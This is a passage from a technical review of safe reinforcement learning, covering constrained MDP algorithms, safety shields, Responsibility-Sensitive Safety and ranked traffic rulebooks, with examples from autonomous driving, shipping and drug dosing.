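The limit itself also involves some averaging, because Wei and colleagues treat the quantity being limited as random and restrict its expected value. If the randomness is only measurement error, this makes little difference, because the true value still meets the limit. But suppose that patients with identical records react differently to the same dose, and that blood pressure falls by about 13 mmHg in nine out of ten patients and by 30 in the tenth. The average fall is about 15, so the dose satisfies a limit of 20 even though it breaks the limit for one patient in ten. A better description of the patient's state could separate the two groups, but the algorithm cannot supply one.

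### Rare dangers and newer results

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in an algorithm called SVAE. Costs can depend on both state and action, and the agent doesn't need to know a safe action in advance. SVAE requires only that a safe policy exists from the starting state. Its violation bound is H√(SAK) + S²AH², which improves to logarithmic growth in the number of episodes if every unsafe action exceeds the threshold by a fixed gap.

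Zuo and colleagues also calculate how many trials an agent needs to recognise an unsafe action. If the action exceeds the threshold by g, the agent needs roughly 1/g² trials, or 100 trials for an excess of 0.1. An action may also be unsafe only because it sometimes leads to a state where every option breaks the limit. If that happens once in 1,000 times, and the only option there exceeds the limit by 0.1, the agent needs about 100,000 trials. The researchers prove, for a simple family of environments, that any reliable test needs on the order of this many trials, so a car takes longest to learn the dangers it meets least often.

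A run of identical harmless results is also weak evidence of safety, because an action that rarely causes harm can be repeated many times before any harm occurs. SVAE therefore does not use the observed variation in cost to assess safety, although it does use the variation in reward to learn faster.

Safety limits can also make learning easier. If the forbidden actions are the ones with unpredictable results, the remaining policies have steadier rewards, and the agent needs fewer episodes to compare them.

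Newer papers do not always use "hard violation" in the same sense. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves a bound on hard violation, but its limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, such as one trip. A trip under the limit cannot make up for one over it, but a safe step can still offset an unsafe one within the same trip.

### What the experiments tested

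Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI in an artificial environment with 5 features over 10,000 three-step episodes, repeated 20 times. It never broke the limit. An ordinary algorithm with a fixed penalty did break it, though less often when the penalty was larger. An algorithm that knew the true costs earned more reward than SLUCB-QVI, as one would expect if having to learn the costs reduces reward.

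They also tested a variant with randomised policies on the Frozen Lake grid, where each move may have at most a 10% chance of leading into danger. Ten moves at that limit carry a 65% chance of entering a danger state.

Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on Frozen Lake over 1,000 episodes of 15 moves, with one move in ten going in an unintended direction. LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored the hazards, with a much lower safety cost, while a Lagrangian-style method learned little. Xiong and colleagues compared SUCBVI with three algorithms designed for limits on total safety cost. SUCBVI came close to the best reward a safe policy can earn, whereas the other three settled on policies with a low expected violation.

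Shi and colleagues present only theory in their main text. Roknilamouki and colleagues simulated a car merging at an intersection, which is the closest of these tests to real driving, and Zuo and colleagues used synthetic environments. These experiments support the proofs on small problems, but none involves a real vehicle or patient.

### What a car or a clinic would have to supply

All six algorithms need a known threshold and a measurement of cost after every step. Their other requirements differ.

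| Algorithm | Source | What the agent must know about safety | Where a safe choice must exist | Costs it can learn | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI | Amani and colleagues | A safe action in every state | Every state | Linear | None, with high probability |
| NCS-LSVI | Roknilamouki and colleagues | A safe action in every state | Every state | Linear | None, with high probability |
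| LSVI-NEW | Shi and colleagues | One safe subgraph and all possible next states | From the starting state | Linear | None, with high probability |
| SUCBVI | Xiong and colleagues | Nothing | From the starting state | Any, for a finite list of states | Total grows at most with √K |
| LSVI-AE | Wei and colleagues | Nothing | Every state | Linear or smooth non-linear | Total grows at most with √K |
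| SVAE | Zuo and colleagues | Nothing | From the starting state | Any, for finite lists of states and actions | Total grows at most with √K |

Braking, the obvious candidate for a car's known safe action, is sometimes dangerous. Braking hard with a lorry close behind can cause a crash, and stopping on a railway crossing is worse than driving on. The developer would therefore need a fallback controller that chooses correctly in every situation, which is close to a shield, a separate component that overrides the learned policy. If such a controller exists, the car can already drive lawfully without learning, and learning only makes it faster or smoother.

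A clinic is in a better position. Amani and colleagues suggest that current practice can serve as the known safe action, and many treatments have an established dose. An infusion pump can also deliver intermediate doses, as star convexity requires. But if the patient's record omits an allergy, the standard dose may be unsafe for that patient, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The aggressive algorithms need no fallback, but they expose people to violations while they learn. A car would run some red lights before learning to stop at them, and early patients in a clinic would receive overdoses before the agent learned to avoid them. If the agent trains in a simulator instead, the bounds hold on the road or the ward only as far as the simulator reproduces the real costs.

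Trial and error is least suited to learning data rules. The agent usually has an obvious safe action, which is to leave the file closed. If it opened files to learn which ones were off limits, it would commit a breach each time it guessed wrong, and it would get no immediate signal that the access was unlawful. The same objection applies to red lights, because the rule is already written down and the agent doesn't need to discover it. Learning from experience makes more sense for physical quantities that no rulebook contains, such as a patient's response to a sedative or a car's stopping distance on ice.

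## The case for enforcing rules outside the learning agent

When the law or a hospital protocol states a rule, developers can program it into a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes. The agent then only has to learn which of the allowed actions work best, and the rule holds even where the agent has learned badly. But the checks are reliable only if the component has accurate information about what each action can lead to.

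### Why accidents are too rare to learn from

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives a statistical reason for keeping safety out of the learning process. In its example, an agent learning to overtake receives a reward between −1 and 1 for each attempt that ends without an accident, and −r for an accident. If accidents have a small probability p, they lower the expected reward by only p × r, so r has to be well above 1/p before the risk affects which policy scores best.

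Suppose a reckless policy completes more overtakes than a cautious one and gets 0.5 more reward per attempt before accident penalties, but causes one accident in a million attempts. A penalty of 100,000 per accident lowers its average reward by 0.1 per attempt, so it still scores higher than the cautious policy. A penalty of 1 million lowers its average reward by 1, so the cautious policy scores higher.

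A penalty of that size makes the reward extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the reward's variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is roughly pr². The table sets r to 1/p, the minimum. Its last column gives the number of attempts needed to reduce the typical error in the estimated mean reward to 0.1.

| Accident probability | Penalty | Variance | Standard deviation | Attempts needed |
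|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 32,000 | 100 billion |

The last row uses the accident probability from the paper. An agent that adjusts its policy after every few thousand attempts would almost never see an accident, so recklessness would look harmless. When an accident did occur, it would cause an adjustment far larger than the others. The usual remedy for noisy rewards is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, but here the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

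Tracking accidents separately from the reward removes the need for a huge penalty, but the agent still needs about a billion attempts, on average, to see one accident. The argument is much weaker for rules that an untrained agent breaks constantly. A car learning in a simulator will run many red lights, and a designer can also penalize near misses, which are far more common than crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, doubt that near misses are a reliable guide to the rarest accidents. They also extend the argument from learning to testing. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. A company would need a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, to show by driving alone that its car is a thousand times safer, and it would have to start again after any change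 to the planning software. Simulation doesn't remove the difficulty, because a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one policy may still miss how human drivers react to an odd manoeuvre that only the next policy makes.

In their 2016 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy into a learned part and a planner that does no learning. The learned part chooses a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby car or go first. The planner turns these choices into a path for the next second and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another car's predicted position. They tried this in a simulated double merge, where cars from two roads have to cross into each other's lanes. They present it as a demonstration and report no accident rates, so the case for the split depends on the statistical argument.

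### Masking, projection and replacement

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) distinguishes three ways a shield can handle a forbidden action: masking, projection and replacement.

Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Suppose a treatment policy gives doses of 0, 5, 10 and 15 milligrams with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the maximum allowed dose is 10 milligrams. The mask removes the 15-milligram dose and scales up the other probabilities to 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. If the agent instead scores each action, the shield can check the actions from highest score to lowest and take the first one that passes the safety check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses a method of this kind as one of its baselines.

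Checking every action works for a short list, but a steering angle or an infusion rate can take any value in a range. Projection lets the agent propose a value and then finds the nearest allowed one:

minimise |a − a_proposed| subject to c(s, a) ≤ d

A proposed dose of 14 milligrams becomes 10. Replacement uses a fixed fallback, such as full braking or the standard dose, regardless of the size of the error.

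The nearest allowed action is not always a sensible one. Roknilamouki and colleagues describe an intersection where a car must either wait or accelerate hard, because moderate acceleration causes a collision. Projection would replace moderate acceleration with whichever of the two safe actions is numerically closer, even if the other is better.

Projection also has to start early enough, so engineers often use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the system is within the rule and zero at the boundary. The shield adjusts the action so that h never falls faster than α × h, where α is a constant. If h is the number of metres to spare beyond a minimum gap, and α is 0.5 per second, a vehicle may close the gap at up to 10 metres per second when it has 20 metres to spare, but only 2 metres per second when it has 4.

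*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) extends this to deadlines, using robots that must reach a moving target in time. Its function is the time left minus the worst-case travel time. With 60 seconds left, a target 100 metres away that can retreat at 1 metre per second could end up 160 metres away. A robot that can always travel at 4 metres per second needs 40 seconds to cover that distance, which leaves 20 seconds for exploring. The calculation requires knowing the target's top speed and assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, which a car can't do.

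### Building a shield from a rule and a model

A maximum dose or a speed limit needs no prediction, because the shield only compares two numbers. A rule about consequences, such as never hitting another vehicle, requires a model of the environment. Researchers typically build the shield in five steps:

1. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".
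2. They translate the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether a run has broken it.
3. They combine the automaton with a model that lists the states, the actions and the states that can follow.
4. They work backward from the violations to find all the states from which the agent can still avoid one.
5. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could take it outside those states.

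The fourth step is essentially the backward calculation in LSVI-NEW, except that LSVI-NEW learns the costs, whereas here the designer supplies everything.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a highway example in which the agent can change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing, and earns extra reward for driving in the leftmost lane. The shield enforces a minimum distance of 20 metres from other vehicles and allows no risk of breaking that limit at any future point. A fixed distance is easy to check, but 20 metres is more than enough in a traffic jam and far too short at high speed.

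### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In a 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance systems, propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS includes a safe distance that depends on speed, and it covers five common-sense rules, on rear-end collisions, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others start. The aim is that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop another car from hitting it.

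For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) − v_f² / (2·b_front))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_front without warning, and the rear car accelerates at a until it responds, then brakes at only b_rear. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

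Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, rear braking of 5 and front braking of 8. These values are only illustrative. The formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Assumption changed | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
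| None | 29 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 | 34 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 44 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 54 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 | 59 m |

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. For the first ρ seconds, the car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The safe action set therefore contains every acceleration when the gap is above d_min, but only braking at b_rear or harder when the gap is below d_min and the response time is over.

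The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. A car that starts in a safe position either stays safe or reaches a moment when the gap becomes too small. From that moment, the required response leaves enough room to stop, even in the worst case, so the car reaches another safe position without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the same-lane part of the theory by computer, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no collisions occur. Its software also flags moments when a simulation departs from the model.

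When several cars are nearby, the rear car computes a limit for each and obeys the strictest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind. Such a requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_front. In the example, a car that keeps a gap of 29 metres could be 5 metres short if the front car brakes at 10 m/s². Setting b_front very high prevents this but makes the car leave such large gaps that traffic can't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. That seems right, since the choice determines how much risk the public accepts in return for smoother traffic.

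### Obeying the collision rules at sea

The most detailed test of a shield built from written traffic law involves ships. Krasowski and Althoff translated the main international rules for avoiding collisions at sea into temporal logic. In simulation, an agent steered a 175-metre container ship towards a goal area and met one other vessel on the way. The agent chose from 49 actions, mostly combinations of acceleration and turning rate.

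A mask restricts these actions according to the situation. If the rules require the ship to keep its course and speed, the mask allows only that action. If the ship must give way, the shield searches for manoeuvres that turn clearly in the required direction and end the risk of collision, assuming the other vessel holds its course. The shield also calculates every position the other vessel could reach in the next three minutes. If the ship's course crosses any of them, an emergency controller takes over.

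Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous encounters, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. They trained ten copies each of three kinds of agent. The baseline agent received a penalty for collisions, the rule-reward agent also earned reward for following the rules, and the safe agent trained with the mask in place. They then tested the first two kinds without the mask and with the mask added after training.

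| Agent | Mask | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-reward | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline | Added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward | Added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Safe | During training and after | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |

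Rewarding the agent for following the rules barely reduced violations, whereas the mask eliminated them. But adding the mask only after training roughly halved the share of runs that reached the goal. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the mask pushed those agents into situations they had rarely met in training. The safe agent, which was trained with the mask, had learned to reach the goal from such situations, and its success rate was only about 4 percentage points below the best unmasked agent's.

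The agents were also tested on 49 encounters from ship-tracking data recorded off the US coast in January 2019, with the agent replacing one of the two vessels. These encounters were easier. Without the mask, the baseline agent reached the goal in 83.1% of runs and the rule-reward agent in 84.7%. With the mask, the rates were 78.3% and 82.4%. The safe agent reached the goal in 78.2% of runs, and the differences among the three masked agents were not statistically significant. The emergency controller was active in 1.8% to 3.0% of steps.

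No masked agent collided or broke a rule in the recorded encounters. Each kind of unmasked agent had a collision rate of 0.41%, which corresponds to two collisions in 490 runs. That is too few to show that the mask prevented collisions in these cases. The evidence on rule violations is clearer, because the unmasked agents averaged about 0.8 violations per run.

The mathematical proof guarantees that the agent follows the formal rules, but not that it avoids collisions. The maritime regulations require a ship in an emergency to minimise risk without defining what that means, so Krasowski and Althoff designed their own emergency manoeuvres and observed that they worked. They limited the study to two vessels because the regulations can conflict when three meet. They also assumed perfect information about the other vessel's position and speed. The agent chose an action every 10 seconds on open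 water, whereas a car in city traffic has to react within a fraction of a second to many road users at once.

### Shields in simulated traffic

The nearest equivalent in driving is in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), who tested shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. One shield prevented collisions with another car at an intersection without traffic lights, and a second protected pedestrians at a crossing. Both had to work with out-of-date sensor readings, so they assumed that the other car or the pedestrian might have done the worst possible thing since the last reading.

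The shields prevented collisions in every test, and they braked earlier as the delay grew. Computing the shield for the intersection took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with a 1.5-second delay. The driver was CARLA's standard driving program, altered to drive recklessly, so the tests show that a shield can restrain a bad driver, but not how its interventions affect a learning agent's success.

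A simpler experiment in the thesis measures how much delayed information reduces performance. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a shield kept it away from a moving child. The robot scored about 50 points in 2,000 steps with current information, but only about 30 with information three steps old.

*PlanRL* (2026) tests learned drivers on a simulated benchmark, with and without an added rule. The rule raised the success rate of Roach, an existing driving agent, from 59% to 68%. The paper's own agent succeeded 70% of the time with the rule and 67% without it, a difference within the margin of error, but the average share of the route it completed fell from 99% to 93%. None of these changes resembles the collapse in the ship experiment. However, the figures measure driving performance and come with no proof that the cars obeyed a traffic rule.

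### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee applies only to its model, which may not match the real world. According to Cano Córdoba, the behaviour of the CARLA shields is undefined when the car reaches a situation that the model treated as impossible. This happened occasionally even in simulation, because the model rounded positions and speeds to a coarse grid. No collision followed in those tests, but on a real road the shield would have no instructions for such a situation, even if the car were in danger. A correct shield can also block every action, and deciding what to do then requires a ranking of the rules.

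Designers can protect against surprises by assuming the worst, but then the car brakes for pedestrians who don't intend to step into the road. They can instead predict what other road users will probably do. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system for intersections without traffic lights that masks actions based on forecasts of where others might be. The agent learned to cross without collisions, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the forecasts are. The same paper notes that other driving studies often use fixed masks that ignore the car's current state.

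In healthcare, how much the patient model matters depends on the rule. An infusion pump can enforce a limit of 10 milligrams an hour without a model, provided the limit is set correctly, and access controls can block a request for patient records without predicting anything. But a shield that must keep blood pressure above a limit has to predict how a particular patient will respond to a drug. If the patient is more sensitive than the model predicts, the shield may approve a harmful dose.

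The ship experiment supports training with the shield in place, but the agent then depends on the shield, which has to be as reliable as a car's brakes. An agent that has never been able to take a forbidden action has no experience of its consequences. It has not learned to avoid the action, and may take it if the shield fails or someone switches it off.

### Robust and probabilistic shields

Designers rarely have an exact model of a road or a patient. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore build the shield from data and allow for estimation error. For each action, they count how often each next state followed and calculate a range that very probably contains the true probability. They then design the shield for the worst values within these ranges.

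Suppose a manoeuvre has caused no violation in 100 trials. The simple estimate of its risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. A shield with a 1% risk limit would allow the manoeuvre if it used the simple estimate. A robust shield, which uses the top of the interval, would block it until about 370 trials had passed without a violation.

The shield limits the probability of breaking the rule at any point in a run. For example, the limit might be 5%, and a turn might usually lead to a clear road, where the lowest achievable risk is 2%, but sometimes to a crowded one, where it is 30%. If the estimated chance of the crowded road is 10%, the total risk is 4.8%, and the turn appears to be within the limit. But if the data are consistent with a chance as high as 20%, the worst-case risk is 7.6%, and the robust shield blocks the turn. After each permitted step, the shield carries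 forward the risk allowance for the situation the agent reached.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit, provided that the true probabilities lie within the ranges. They tested the shield on media streaming, a grid world and versions of Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When data were limited, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level. The robust shields met that level but earned less reward until they had more data. In one version of Pacman, small samples left too much uncertainty to build a robust shield. The researchers measured safety over only 15 test runs at a time, so the proof is better evidence than the measurements.

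Even a robust shield needs some prior knowledge. Observations alone cannot prove that an event never happens, so the designer must either list the possible next states or assume that each one has at least some minimum probability. The probability ranges also cover only sampling error. If the data come from one city and the car drives in another where people brake later, the true probabilities may fall outside those ranges.

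*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known model and examines shields that may accept some risk. Classical shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely, which may leave very few actions available. An older alternative, the δ-shield, blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. It checks each action separately, so small risks can add up. For example, two successive risks of 6% give a total risk of 11.6%, which exceeds a limit of 10%.

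Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose half of all trips pass junction A and the other half pass junction B. Each junction offers one safe manoeuvre and one that certainly breaks the rule, and the limit allows violations on at most half of all trips. A policy that breaks the rule only at A and a policy that breaks it only at B are both within the limit. The shield has information only about the current trip, so it can't distinguish between policies, and leaving both of these unchanged means permitting the violation at each junction. A third policy could then break the rule on every trip.

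Their solution is a shield that starts out strict and permits more actions as it processes records of past situations and choices, without ever exceeding the limit. In their experiments, these shields permitted significantly more actions than other safe shields, though they can need a very large number of records.

The methods in both papers limit the probability of a violation over a whole run, so a policy that the shield permits may still break the rule occasionally. Setting that limit to zero would enforce the rule at every decision, but the shield would then tend to block almost everything that carries a risk, as classical shields do. This causes little difficulty at a red light the car can see in time, because the car can nearly always stop, but it would rule out any sedative that carries an unavoidable risk.

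## The case for ranked rules when they conflict

A car that detects a red light too late to stop has no lawful action left. Suppose it is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) and is 10 metres from the stop line when it detects the light. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 15² / (2 × 8), or about 14 metres, to stop. If it brakes fully, it crosses the line at about 8 metres per second and stops about 4 metres into the junction. Any other action takes it over the line faster. The rule "never cross on red" forbids all of these actions, so it can't be used to choose between them.

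Some researchers rank the rules so that when a car cannot obey them all, it breaks the less important one. But the car can avoid many of these conflicts by planning ahead.

### Keeping out of dead ends

The car is in a dead end because of what it did earlier. If lights could turn red without warning, a car that must never cross on red would have to keep its speed v, at a distance x from the line, within

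v² ≤ 2 × 8 × x

This allows a speed of 12.6 metres per second at 10 metres from the line, 4 at 1 metre, and zero at the line, so no car could drive through a green light without risking a violation.

A yellow light solves this problem. Suppose it lasts 3 seconds and the law allows cars to cross during it. The car in the example was 55 metres away when the yellow appeared, and could have waited another 2.7 seconds before braking. A car only 10 metres away at that moment would cross in 0.7 seconds, well before the red. With braking b and a yellow of Y seconds, a car has a lawful option if

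x ≥ v² / (2b) (it can stop) or x ≤ v × Y (it can reach the line in time)

Ignoring reaction time, a car can always either stop at the light or reach it before red if the yellow time Y is at least v / (2b), where v is the car's speed and b is its braking deceleration. At 15 metres per second, that is 0.94 seconds on a dry road. On ice, where braking might be only 2 metres per second squared, it is 3.75 seconds. With a 3-second yellow, a car on ice between 45 and 56 metres away can therefore neither stop nor arrive in time. To avoid this, it has to approach at 12 metres per second or less, so the red-light rule limits its speed before the light turns yellow.

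Xiong and colleagues do not assume a known safe action in every state, and they find such limits with their backward calculation. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can miss them. In a simulated emergency-braking task, a controller that planned five steps ahead kept driving until the danger came within those five steps, then braked as hard as it could, but too late. A learned policy made a similar mistake after 50 training steps and avoided it after 10,000. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict violations beyond the planning horizon. On recorded German motorway traffic, their planner used these predictions to avoid violations it would otherwise have detected too late.

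In medicine, a dead end can be much harder to recognise. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) studies states from which treatment can no longer prevent death, although the patient may survive for some time. A warning is most useful just before such a state, when a different treatment might still help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assumes that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps of entering a dead end. That assumption fits braking better than illness, where the decisive mistake may come days before death.

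Foresight cannot prevent every conflict between rules. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo robotaxi that swerved into the next lane, almost into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. The car could not both keep its lane and avoid the rider.

### How a rulebook chooses

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Each rule gives every possible course of events a score of zero or more, based on how badly those events break the rule. The designer may rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave them unranked.

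Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than x. When the rules are ranked in a single list, this becomes lexicographic order. We compare the paths on the top rule first, and on each lower rule only if they tie on every rule above it.

Each score needs to reflect how badly a rule is broken. If obeying the speed limit scores 0 and any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit once can't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid a collision.

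One of their examples has an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths. Suppose that the lane boundary is a solid line.

| Path | Remains blocked | Crosses the line | Comes too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c: crosses the line | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
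| d: crosses the line on a longer path | No | Yes | No | Longest |

If the priorities are blockage, line, clearance and length, in that order, path a loses on the first rule. Of the other three, only b stays within the line, so b wins. If clearance ranks above the line, c and d beat b, and c wins because it is shorter. If the designer leaves clearance and the line unranked, c still beats d, but neither b nor c ranks above the other. nuTonomy's planner stayed in the lane under the first ranking and crossed its boundary under the second.

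Suppose the obstacle is a broken-down lorry that fills the lane, so that b is impossible. Waiting behind the lorry breaks no traffic law, but path c still wins under both rankings, only because getting past a blockage ranks above obeying the line. If the line ranked higher, the car would wait until someone towed the lorry away. Ranking blockages above the line requires the designer to define "blockage" so that it excludes a queue at a red light. The designer also has to rank a rule against collisions above both, so that the car waits for oncoming traffic.

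### Who should set the ranking

The priorities near the top can decide who gets hurt. In another test, nuTonomy's planner was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the planner's lane and one in the opposite lane, and it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that were its own fault ranked above the others, it stayed in its lane and hit the oncoming vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set priorities concerning safety and liability. This test supports their argument, because the second ranking allows more physical harm in order to avoid blame.

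The public may be able to agree on a ranking, though not completely. Chang and colleagues' default ranking matched people's preferences between pairs of simulated driving paths about 81% of the time. That is close to the best one could expect, because a typical individual agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time. Adapting the ranking to each scenario raised the match to about 86%. For example, when pedestrians walked up close to the car, the car would swerve to keep its distance under the default ranking, but most people wanted it to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people blamed the pedestrians for the lack of space.

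The rulebooks are also far from complete. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that a rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses 25. Two, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no path can break. The paper also gives yielding to priority traffic the same rank as limits on jerky driving.

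### Ranking or weighting

Giving each rule a weight and adding up the penalties, instead of ranking the rules, has the same weakness as any fixed penalty. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, describe how a car may drive into an obstacle because the total penalty for waiting behind it exceeds the penalty for a collision. Under a strict ranking with collisions at the top, no amount of waiting can outweigh a collision.

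Strict rankings are harder to compute. The usual method finds the best result for the top rule, then keeps that result fixed while optimising the next rule. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with a planner that samples random paths. The planner had to discard every path that fell short on an earlier rule, and it found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios.

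Their alternative rounds each violation to one of a few levels and combines the levels into a single score. For a car overtaking a broken-down vehicle, it is

score = 32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + lane violation

Here collision is 0 or 1, lost progress runs from 0 to 7, and lane violation runs from 0 to 3. The last two terms add up to at most 31, so they cannot outweigh a collision. A path that overtakes and returns to the lane scores 5, one that stays in the lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48.

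Weights can therefore reproduce a strict ranking if each rule has a limited number of levels, but the rounding hides small differences. In the traffic scenarios, collisions had only two levels, so a gentle impact counted the same as a severe one under the collision rule. The method took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan instead of 4.9. In one scenario, the car pulled out of its lane to let an ambulance pass and then returned, because making way ranked above keeping to the lane.

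Ranked rules are also harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead, who might stumble into the road. Slowing down could encourage some of them to cross. If the car always chose the path with the lowest collision risk, the other rules would matter only when two paths carried exactly the same risk, which would almost never happen. So a usable ranking has to treat very small differences in risk as ties.

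### Learning when to cross a solid line

*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether an agent can learn such exceptions. The team created 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. In each, an object blocks the car's lane along an 80-metre route, and the car has to cross a solid line and return. The paper describes this as a permitted exception in German traffic law, citing a driving-licence website.

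They tested two learning algorithms, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises within it, and Rainbow, which learns directly from experience. Both received overhead images of the scene. The agent earned 60 points for finishing in the correct lane and 10 for finishing outside it, and lost points for colliding and for leaving its lane or the road. Near an obstacle, the penalties for leaving the lane or the road fell to a tenth of their normal size, while the collision penalty stayed the same.

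Neither algorithm could handle the scenarios when it controlled steering and acceleration directly, and the adjusted penalties made no clear difference. DreamerV3 did much better when it chose a sideways position and a separate planner turned this into a smooth path. The adjusted penalties improved this version further, though it still did not complete every scenario. Most failures occurred because the car returned to its lane too early.

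The agent learned how to get past an obstacle but not when the exception applied, because the software used exact data from the simulator to detect the obstacle and lower the penalties. The two performance measures, distance travelled and successful return to the lane, also do not measure whether the agent would cross a solid line unnecessarily.

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later addressed part of this problem by training a small classifier to recognise when a car is breaking less formal rules, such as making way for an emergency vehicle or stopping for a school bus. A large vision-language model, which interprets images and text, labelled the training examples. In the CARLA driving simulator, the classifier was about as accurate as the large model and fast enough to run ten times a second. It warns of a violation but does not decide which rule should take priority when rules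 conflict.

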